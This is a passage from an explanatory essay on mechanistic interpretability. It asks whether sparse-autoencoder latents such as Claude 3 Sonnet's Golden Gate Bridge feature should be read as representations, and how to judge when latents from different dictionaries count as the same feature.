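# Do features and circuits found in neural networks have to be read as representations?

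## What do researchers report when they report a feature or a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the computations inside it. Its best-known results are *features* and *circuits*. A feature is an internal quantity that rises and falls with something recognisable in the input, such as a mention of a particular city. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together produce some piece of behaviour. Researchers usually say that a feature like the one above "represents" the city. Philosophers have long argued over what we commit ourselves to by saying that a brain represents something, and it isn't obvious that we need the word to describe findings about networks. A sparer description would list only the feature's causes and effects, meaning which inputs raise it and which outputs change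 when someone alters it.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of *layers*. Each layer applies a computation whose constants, the *parameters*, come from training and stay the same for every input. The numbers that a given input produces along the way are the network's *activations*. A single slot in a layer's list is a *neuron*.

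In a transformer, the architecture behind today's AI assistants, the layers share a workspace. Every token position has one running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and each layer reads the list and adds its own results to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ as a sum, which in shortened form is

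$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial list. $\text{Attn}_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention module, which carries information between token positions, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of the layer's second module, which transforms each position separately. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what each part added to it.

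A list of $D$ numbers is also a point in a $D$-dimensional space, called the *activation space*. For any direction $\phi$ in this space, the product $\phi \cdot h$ measures how far the activation $h$ extends along $\phi$. A neuron is the special case in which $\phi$ picks out a single number from the list. Nothing in the residual stream's arithmetic distinguishes these single-number directions from the others, so there is no prior reason to expect the interesting quantities to lie along them.

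Individual neurons mostly don't seem to correspond to single features. Many are *polysemantic*, meaning they are active for several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. Only $D$ directions in a $D$-dimensional space can all be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, and a network can use those if it tolerates some interference between them. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

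The older way to find a direction is the *linear probe*. A researcher records the network's activations on inputs that have some property and inputs that lack it, then trains a simple classifier (often logistic regression) to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights give the direction. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. They argue that a successful probe justifies the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not the claim that the model represents refusal there.

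### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its maker went looking for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation $x$,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

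The vectors $d_i$ are the decoder directions, which make up the dictionary, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of $d_i$ in the sum for input $x$. The encoder computes $f_i(x)$ using its own weights $w_i$ and offset $c_i$, then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and so leaves most of the activations at zero. The vector $b$ is a constant offset. Each index $i$ corresponds to one *latent*, a unit of the SAE with its own direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i(x)$, which researchers propose as a candidate feature.

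Training looks for the values that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\,\right]$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\mathbb{E}_x$ an average over many activations. The first term is squared error. The second charges for every latent in use, at a price set by $\lambda$, and this is what makes the sums short. The factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, the length of the direction, closes a loophole: without it the SAE could halve every $f_i$ and double every $d_i$, which leaves the reconstruction untouched and cuts the penalty in half.

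This objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts and has no term for cities or bridges. A person or another language model labels a latent afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active and proposing a description of what they share.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the network, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. Roughly 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In a random sample of latents from the smallest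 SAE, 82 per cent had no neuron in the preceding layers that correlated with them above 0.3, so most of these latents did not simply duplicate a single earlier neuron. The team said it had no rigorous method for settling whether the latents capture the model's own computation.

### Circuits

A *circuit* is a group of network components that researchers claim work together to produce a given behaviour. If we draw the network's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is a subgraph. The nodes may be features or pieces of architecture, such as attention modules. Barez and colleagues distinguish two styles of circuit research. One looks for the smallest set of architectural components that can reproduce a capability, such as comparing two numbers, across a whole dataset of prompts. The other takes a single prompt and traces how features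 influence one another in sequence to produce the network's answer.

Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet contains a simple forerunner of the single-prompt style. They gave the model the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and it correctly completed it with "Sacramento". They then switched off the active latents one at a time and measured how much each removal weakened the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects were those they had labelled Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they instead asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects, but those for California and Los Angeles now mattered little, as one would hope.

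They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and it gives the nodes of a circuit without the edges, since they measured each latent's effect on the answer but not the latents' effects on one another. The labels make the list look like a line of reasoning from player to team to city to state to capital. Without the labels, the finding is that five numbered directions in activation space affect the choice between two tokens.

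### One word for two things

Researchers use the word "feature" in two senses, sometimes within a few paragraphs. Templeton and colleagues first write that networks "represent meaningful concepts – referred to as features – as directions in their activation spaces". Here a feature is something the text is about. When they describe the SAE, they use the word for a part of the SAE itself: "We refer to the units of this high-dimensional layer as 'features.'" *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for interpretability researchers, finds the same inconsistency in two of the field's founding papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) mostly wrote of features as parts of the network and occasionally as properties of images; Elhage and colleagues (2022) did the reverse.

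Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the internal state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. On a map, the vehicle is a line of ink and the content is a stretch of coast. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend the distinction to interpretability researchers because it separates two research questions that the word "feature" conflates. The first is which contents a model represents, for example whether it represents facts about cities or only facts about how words for cities occur in text. The second is which parts of the network carry those contents, whether single neurons, directions, or something else. The ambiguity disappears if we use "feature" only for the internal quantity and call the property it tracks its content.

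The term "vehicle" doesn't remove the disagreement, because calling a state a vehicle already implies that it represents something. Williams and colleagues accept this. They define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour, and they hold that explaining a network by its features is explaining it by representations in this sense. Other definitions require much less. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is simply a subspace of the activation space, and showing that it means anything takes further evidence. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to the concept's presence or expression. Three papers that each reported "a feature" under a different one of these definitions would be making claims of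 quite different strength.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The differences are easiest to see in an example. In May 2024, latent 31,164,353 in the largest of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries became briefly famous. Its strongest activations fell almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a version of the model online for 24 hours with this latent turned up. *Golden Gate Claude*, the company's announcement of the demonstration, reports that when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

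One can state what the researchers found at four strengths:

1. The latent's activation correlates with the presence of the Golden Gate Bridge in the input.
2. The latent depends on such inputs, and changing it changes what the model writes about the bridge. This is the **causal reading**.
3. The latent represents the Golden Gate Bridge. This is the **representational reading**.
4. The latent is a symbol for the Golden Gate Bridge. This is the **symbolic reading**.

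There is a good deal of evidence for the correlation. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the proposed label) to 3 (a clean match), and inputs that produced strong activations consistently scored high. They also tested the latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The latent had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary on every passage. It also activated on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text.

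The latent also activates weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes from shortly after the release, objects to the latent's name because most of the time that it is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues concede that weak activations are less specific, but answer that the largest activations affect behaviour most. That seems a fair defence of the label as a guide to what the latent does when it is strongly active, but the label is too narrow to describe everything that activates it. The team found it harder to measure how reliably the latent activates whenever the bridge is present, and offered the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

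Correlation and causal influence can differ inside a network. In the Kobe Bryant example, only three of the ten most strongly active latents were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer. The California latent had the second-largest effect but ranked 97th by activation. The causal reading therefore needs separate evidence, which for the bridge latent comes from the steering experiment. The researchers fixed its activation at ten times the highest value they had observed, on a prompt unrelated to bridges, and the model began to produce text identifying itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had chosen the label solely from the inputs on which the latent was active, so the match between the label and the effect on outputs is some evidence that the label also describes the latent's causal role. This leaves open how much an intervention at ten times the observed maximum shows about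 how the network normally works.

The representational reading allows for error. If the latent's content is the Golden Gate Bridge, then the latent misrepresents the input when it activates on a different bridge, because that content is false of the input. On the causal reading there is no error, because the different bridge is just another input that activates the latent. The weak activations on other landmarks could therefore be explained in several ways. The latent may partly misrepresent those landmarks as the Golden Gate, or its content may have been wider all along, something like "famous sights, this one above all". Templeton and colleagues also mention that the strength of activation may express the model's confidence, or that the stray activity may be interference from overlapping directions or a flaw in the dictionary. Someone interested only in causes and effects can record the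 activation levels without deciding what the latent's content is. Saying that the latent represents the bridge does require deciding, and so requires some account of what gives an internal state its content, on which philosophers disagree.

Researchers move from causal claims to representational ones without much notice. The same team found a latent that is active on code for functions that add numbers. When they held it at a high value and asked the model for the output of a multiplication function on 1 and 2, the model answered 3 instead of 2. They described the model as "tricked" into believing that it had to do an addition. That may be true, but the experiment itself showed only that holding the latent at a high value changed the model's answer to this prompt.

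The symbolic reading adds conditions on how the vehicles work. A symbol is discrete, as a word is, and reusable, so the same symbol can appear in a sentence about tolls and a sentence about fog. It also combines with other symbols by rules that respond to their arrangement, which is how "the bridge is longer than the tunnel" and "the tunnel is longer than the bridge" can differ in meaning while sharing every word. Interpretability researchers seldom claim outright that features are symbols. The closest they come is an analogy in Chris Olah's informal note of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its feature directions to the program's variables. He suggests that finding interpretable features is arguably the field's central task, just as a reverse engineer must first work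 out what each location in memory stands for. But a variable may hold only a number, so one can accept the analogy without concluding that features are symbols. The SAE formula doesn't require symbols either, because it is a sum, and the order of its terms makes no difference. If the bridge latent takes part in anything like a grammar, the evidence has to come from how the rest of the network uses it.

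Each claim on this list is stronger than the one before, and researchers often cite the same experiments in support of all of them. This raises the question of what evidence would justify moving from correlation to cause, from cause to content, and from content to symbols. It also raises the question of whether any explanation of what a network does, or any practical use of these findings, requires the later claims.

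## When do two findings count as the same feature?

Suppose a second team trains its own SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet and also finds a latent that is most active on the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent will have a different number, because the order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, and its direction will probably differ a little too. Whether the two teams have found the same feature affects every later claim about what the feature causes or represents. If each new SAE yielded different units, "the network has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge" would be a statement about one SAE, and perhaps not about the network at all.

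### Four criteria

We could compare the two latents in four ways. They might have the same direction in activation space, be active to the same degree on the same inputs, have the same effect on the network's output, or have the same content. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give formulas for everything except content. Write $d_j$ for the direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1, and $h_j(x)$ for its activation on input $x$. For latents $j$ and $k$,

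$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{direction:}\quad & d_j \cdot d_k \\
\text{activation pattern:}\quad & \frac{\langle h_j, h_k\rangle}{\lVert h_j\rVert\,\lVert h_k\rVert} \\
\text{effect:}\quad & \frac{\langle e_j, e_k\rangle}{\lVert e_j\rVert\,\lVert e_k\rVert}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\langle u, v\rangle$ is the average of $u(x) \cdot v(x)$ over inputs, and $\lVert u\rVert = \sqrt{\langle u, u\rangle}$. The network's activation on input $x$ is $a$, and $F$ is the function that the rest of the network applies to $a$ to produce the output. Deleting latent $j$'s contribution changes the output by $e_j(x) = F(a - h_j(x)\,d_j) - F(a)$. Each formula is a cosine, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

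The criteria can disagree completely. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for direction and activation pattern, even for dictionaries that reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, suppose a layer's activations all lie along one direction, and a dictionary has two latents with this direction, one active on English text and the other on French. Their directions are identical, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. Now suppose the activations always have equal components along two perpendicular directions, with one latent for each. These latents have identical activation patterns, but the cosine similarity of their directions is 0. If the rest of the network responds only to the sum of the two components, deleting either latent also has the same effect.

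When the rest of the network is linear, a fixed matrix $J$ turns a change in the activation into a change in the output, and the effect similarity becomes a product:

$$\text{effect} = \text{activation pattern} \times \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

For real networks this is an approximation that works best for small deletions. It implies that two latents can score high for effect only if they are active on similar inputs, so the English and French latents score 0. But if a researcher steers the model by adding their shared direction to an activation, the intervention is the same whichever latent she had in mind. "The same effect" can therefore mean the same effect on inputs where the latents are normally active, or the same effect wherever a researcher adds their direction.

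Sameness of content is harder to test. In W. V. Quine's example, the creatures with hearts are, as far as anyone knows, the same creatures as those with kidneys. Having a heart is still a different property from having kidneys, so a latent active on exactly those creatures might have either content. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, avoid the problem by defining a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, which in effect merges content with activation pattern. They defend this as a description of what researchers already do, since people label latents by looking at the inputs that activate them. That description seems right, but this approach makes sameness depend on which inputs someone tested. In a very small language model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the same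 pairs of SAEs agreed slightly less on stories about families than on stories about animals, though the difference did not carry over reliably to larger models.

Two latents from those SAEs were both most active on the words "mom", "dad" and "my", and a person would probably have given them the same label. Suvorikova and colleagues treated each latent's share of its dictionary's total squared activation as a quantity to distribute over the latents of the other dictionary, favouring transfers between similar activation patterns. Almost 99 per cent of the first latent's share went to the second, but this made up only about 55 per cent of the second latent's share. The rest came from other latents. So the first latent fits almost entirely inside the second, but the reverse is not true. Unlike identity, this relation comes in degrees and can be stronger in one direction than the other.

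### Matching by threshold

Most studies compare directions and count two latents as a match if their cosine exceeds a threshold. Suppose dictionary A contains $a = (1, 0)$ and dictionary B contains $b_1 = (0.95, 0.31)$ and $b_2 = (0.95, -0.31)$. Each of $b_1$ and $b_2$ has a cosine of about 0.95 with $a$, but their cosine with each other is only about 0.81. With a threshold of 0.9, $a$ matches both $b_1$ and $b_2$, but they don't match each other. Matching in this sense can't be identity, because if $a$ were the same feature as both $b_1$ and $b_2$, then $b_1$ and $b_2$ would have to be the same feature.

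The usual threshold for cosine similarity in this literature is 0.7, which allows an angle of almost 46 degrees. Two directions that each match a third can therefore be slightly more than 90 degrees apart, since the cosine of twice the angle is $2(0.7)^2 - 1 = -0.02$. But random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.7 is far above chance and is good evidence that two latents are related somehow.

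Some researchers require one-to-one matching, so that each latent has at most one partner. In the example, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are equally close to $a$, so the choice between them would be arbitrary. A chain of one-to-one matches through several dictionaries can also still end far from where it started. The percentage of latents that a study reports as "shared" depends on how close a resemblance the researchers chose to count as a match.

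### Splitting and absorption

In the two-dimensional example, one might say that $a$ has split into $b_1$ and $b_2$. Researchers call it *feature splitting* when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an early case from Bricken and colleagues (2023). A small SAE had a latent that was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three such latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes plain text.

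Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised split in which the new latents keep the old latent's direction and divide its inputs among themselves. A new latent that takes over a fraction $p$ of the old one's squared activation has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{p}$ with it. If the split is into three equal parts, each new latent has a similarity of about 0.58 with the old one and 0 with the other two. Counting by direction therefore gives one feature, while counting by activation pattern gives four, including the original.

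*Absorption* is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the problem with an example based on work by Chanin and colleagues (2024): a dictionary has a general latent for words that start with L and a specific latent for the word "lion", and the general latent is silent on "lion". The sparsity penalty explains why training might produce this. Suppose that the underlying directions are $a_L$ and $a_{\text{lion}}$, perpendicular and of length 1, and that on the word "lion" both are present with strength $z$. Then

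$$z\,a_L + z\,a_{\text{lion}} = z\,(a_L + a_{\text{lion}})$$

The left side uses two latents and has a penalty of $2z$. The right side uses one latent with a longer direction and has a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,z$. Reconstruction is equally good, so the objective is lower when the "lion" latent includes the L direction and the general latent stays inactive.

If "lion" had accounted for 4 per cent of the general latent's squared activation before this change, the latent's activation similarity with its earlier version would be $\sqrt{0.96}$, or about 0.98, and its direction would not have changed. The two versions would count as the same feature under any threshold in use. But somebody who relied on the latent to find every word starting with L would miss "lion", and would not find the gap by reading the passages on which the latent is most active.

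### Different seeds

An SAE's training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*. If SAEs find units that are really in the network, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to get the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors, which detect latents, and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this test, 42 per cent of the latents were shared. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 per cent.

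They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model. On average, about 35 per cent of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The number of unmatched latents was still falling slowly as they added seeds, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that doesn't.

These percentages depend heavily on the training setup. The SAEs used TopK, an activation function that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 reported that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The 42 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the network divides into real units, because some of the disagreement arises from training,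 which can settle in any of many local optima.

Some orphans had excellent labels, although on average orphans' labels predicted their activity less well than other features' labels did. One orphan was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at distinguishing passages that activated it from passages that didn't. The matching paired it with a feature in the other SAE that was active on short strings of characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10.

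A good label is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random parameters, and automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions of the latents. These networks had learned nothing, but the text fed into them has structure, and an SAE can presumably pick up some of it from the activations. Joshi and colleagues cite the result as a reason not to treat high labelling scores as proof that an SAE has found the right units. The same caution applies to a latent that recurs across seeds, because if it tracks a regularity in the text, every SAE might find it whether or not the network uses it.

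Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which latents recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in a chosen SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent had a match in about three quarters of them, but many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between.

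The unstable latents (those that reappeared in at most 5 per cent of runs) had less effect on what the network does. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. To allow for this, the team deleted four unstable latents for every stable one and passed the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. Deleting even a large number of unstable latents made the model's next-token predictions only a little worse, while deleting far fewer stable ones made them much worse. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, against 11 per cent for stable latents, whose descriptions were more often about phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings. Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern in three small language models, where the weakest latents together carried only a tenth of the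 squared activation but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the disagreement between seeds.

Much of the instability may come from a choice of axes. Take a three-dimensional space with the usual three axes. The directions

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

are also perpendicular to one another and span the same space. No cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is greater than 0.67. Two dictionaries built on these sets would have no latents in common at a threshold of 0.7, although they would cover exactly the same space.

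Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in their SAEs. The unstable latents of one SAE lay mostly in a subspace that also captured the unstable latents of the others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a paper on theories of what neural networks represent in common, gives a reason to expect this. Reordering or rescaling an SAE's latents doesn't change its output, and some changes of axes within a group of latents that are active together can leave the output almost unchanged. On this view, the seed affects which axes an SAE learns more than it affects the subspace.

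However, agreement on this subspace is much less specific than agreement on a plane or a line. The subspace has an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the activation space, so it contains about 60 per cent of the squared length of a random direction. The finding does show that an SAE lacking a latent found in another SAE may still capture the same information, since it may have divided up the same region differently.

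### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs don't find a *canonical* set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller ones). If they are right, a bigger dictionary may not produce a definitive list, even if seeds disagree mainly on rare latents.

One test of completeness used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that was missing. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information already there and should replace the latents it resembles. Latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 mostly improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs were missing some information altogether,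 not just describing it more coarsely.

To test whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are atomic, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Many of those directions turned out to be sums of a few simpler ones. The direction of a latent for Einstein decomposed into directions they labelled "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They explain this with an example about coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six latents and use two for each input, such as "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one per input. Because the sparsity penalty rewards using fewer latents per input, a larger dictionary may learn composites instead of finer parts.

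The Einstein result shows that one can write a direction as a short sum. Researchers would still have to intervene on the parts of that sum to show that the network assembles the direction from them, or that later layers respond to them separately.

Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the best evidence so far that something close to them exists. They assume that a network's activations are sums of directions from one fixed list of $M$ atoms, with at most $K$ atoms in use at a time. They prove that if the inputs combine the atoms freely enough, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer directions per input, and any dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions must use at least $2K$ of them for some input. They also show that a dictionary too small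 to hold all the atoms will still tend to contain the most common ones. If the assumption is true, latents from small SAEs should reappear in larger SAEs, and SAEs trained on different data should have overlapping latents.

Both predictions held up in two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, at a cosine of 0.7, in all five larger sizes. Matching by correlation of activations instead gave 60 per cent for one model and 66 per cent for the other. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. The median for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, was 1 per cent.

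Splitting also reversed in some cases. Among latents for words beginning with particular letters, the best match for "begins with a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more latents per input, which suggests that splitting may come largely from allowing too few latents per input.

The uniqueness proof is compatible with the coloured-shapes example because it requires the strengths of the atoms to vary independently. If "blue" and "square" are simply on or off, the nine-latent dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly with half as many active latents. But if an input can be strongly blue and weakly square, or the other way round, the dictionary fails because a single "blue square" direction cannot reproduce both. The disagreement between Leask and Peng therefore depends partly on how freely the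 strengths of different features vary in real activations, which one could measure.

When contents are nested, so that "jazz" is never active without "music", for example, Peng and colleagues can prove only that a large dictionary recovers which inputs activate each atom. The directions stay partly arbitrary, because one can shift some of the "music" direction from one latent to the other and adjust the strengths to keep the sum the same. In such cases, the activation pattern rather than the direction identifies a feature. It is also not yet known whether the results carry over from embedding models to the inner layers of text-generating language models, where most of the instability findings come from.

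### Whether there are discrete units

All of these comparisons assume that there are units for the dictionaries to find. This assumption is usually called the *linear representation hypothesis*, which has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, networks carry some contents as directions. Latents like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge are good evidence for this, at least if they are read as representations. In the strong version, everything a network computes with is a direction with its own role. Many researchers have also assumed that each direction has one content that a person could recognise. Together with the strong version, this makes up the *strong feature hypothesis*. If it were true, a complete catalogue of features would be a complete description of the network.

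The strong version is much harder to defend than the weak version, partly because there is no obvious list of simple contents for the features to have. For example, "dog" could be simple or a combination of breeds, and if it is simple, it is unclear whether "greyhound" is too. A dictionary as large as its data set could reconstruct the data perfectly by giving every input its own latent, but this would explain nothing, so the number of features cannot just be the largest number that an SAE will produce.

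Some parts of a computation may also have no content that this kind of catalogue would record. For example, a program that repeats a procedure keeps a count of its steps. A network might do the same, and its computation would need the count even though the count didn't match anything in the input. No one could then tell what the count was for from the passages that activate it.

Some of what a system can do may not be located in any single state. Suppose a chess program searches many moves ahead and chooses one move over another because the resulting positions are better on average. One of its states records the choice, but no state has to represent the reason. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, called this kind of knowledge *tacit*. A system has it by being disposed to act in the right way, and listing the system's internal states won't reveal it.

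These arguments show that the strong hypothesis could be false, but not that it is false of current language models. A defender can reply that a transformer's single pass through its layers is nothing like a deep chess search. That reply needs evidence, though, and a long list of features that fit the hypothesis can't provide it, because the hypothesis is about everything in the network.

There is at least one clear kind of exception to the picture of one content per direction. Engels and colleagues (2024) examined a cluster of GPT-2 latents that are active on the names of weekdays. As Leask and colleagues report, when one reconstructs activations from this cluster alone, the days form a cycle. An idealised version would place day $t$ at

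$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{7}\right)$$

Both numbers are needed to identify the day. If Sunday is day 0, for example, Monday and Saturday have the same first coordinate. The natural unit here is a circle in a plane, which an SAE can only approximate with a handful of directions around the edge. The number and position of these directions might well depend on the seed and the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose suggest that differences between their SAEs could arise in this way. Bhalla and colleagues (2026), whose work Gerasimov and colleagues discuss, argue more generally that content with several dimensions allows several equally valid sets of latents, so we should expect different seeds to produce different latents.

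Treating the plane as the feature would solve the problem for weekdays, and Joshi and colleagues' definition of a feature as any subspace permits it. But then a feature is no longer a single number that goes up and down. Zhang and colleagues' geometry adds a complication. A single ReLU latent divides the activation space with one flat boundary, so it can pick out a set of inputs exactly only if such a boundary separates them from all other inputs. A set that lies in the middle of others needs several latents that are all active at once only for inputs in that set, and each of them may also be active on unrelated inputs outside it. The group then has a content that no single latent has, and a search through the latents one by one would miss it.

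### One decomposition or several

Some researchers have responded by continuing to look for the right decomposition, with larger SAEs or different methods. Peng and colleagues' results give them a reason to think that scale will help. If there is a right decomposition, then a network either contains a given feature or doesn't, regardless of which dictionaries people train. An SAE is then an instrument for detecting features, and a latent that appears in only one of nine runs is either an error or a real feature that the other eight missed.

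Joshi and colleagues also want better methods, but they claim less for the results. They argue that sparsity alone doesn't single out one set of features, and that researchers need data in which the relevant properties change separately. A type of SAE trained on pairs of inputs that differ in a few respects can provably recover the properties that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, training can't separate them. On their account, the evidence identifies a class of explanations that fit it equally well, which doesn't settle which entities exist in the network.

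Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single right answer. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells or molecules, and no level is more the real mechanism than the others. Williams and colleagues suggest treating networks the same way. A decomposition is good if it helps with prediction, control or understanding, and different purposes may call for different ones. On this view, feature splitting is not an anomaly. Coarse and fine dictionaries are like maps at different scales, and neither has the correct number of features. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide activation space, not as a list of what the model really uses.

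On this pluralist view, "the network contains a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge" is incomplete until someone specifies the decomposition. Given a dictionary, it is still a fact that a certain latent is active on certain inputs and that changing it changes the output. But pluralists don't infer that the network is built out of such units just because the dictionary has one. They do need some limit on what counts as a decomposition, because unrestricted re-description would provably let almost any network count as running almost any algorithm.

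Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose that researchers treat the choice of unit for each finding as a hypothesis and check what survives when the conditions change. Sometimes a single latent will survive. In other cases it will be a subspace, or an algorithm that stays recognisable when different components carry it out in different models. This case-by-case approach seems to fit the evidence better than a general verdict on whether units are real. A latent that appears in nearly all of 96 SAEs, and whose removal damages the model's predictions, can reasonably be attributed to the network itself. For the rare latents that don't recur, one can usually say only that the network distinguishes something in that region of its activation space.

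Claims of absence are much harder to support on either view. If a search of one dictionary finds no latent for some content, the network may lack that content. But a dictionary trained with another seed might have a latent for it, or the content might be spread over several latents or absorbed into a more specific one.

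## What does intervening on a feature establish?

A researcher may claim that a candidate feature carries some information, so that anyone who knew its value could tell, for example, whether the text mentions a city. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information to produce its output. Stronger still is the claim that the feature has a particular role, such as controlling which of two names the network repeats. A probe supports only the first claim, so researchers use interventions to test the other two. Hu and colleagues point out that neuroscientists had to learn the same distinctions. They can use activity across much of the visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

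A tiny network makes the differences easy to see. It takes in a number $x$, computes three hidden values and produces an output $y$:

$$h = (m, c, d) = (x, x, 0), \qquad y = m + 2d$$

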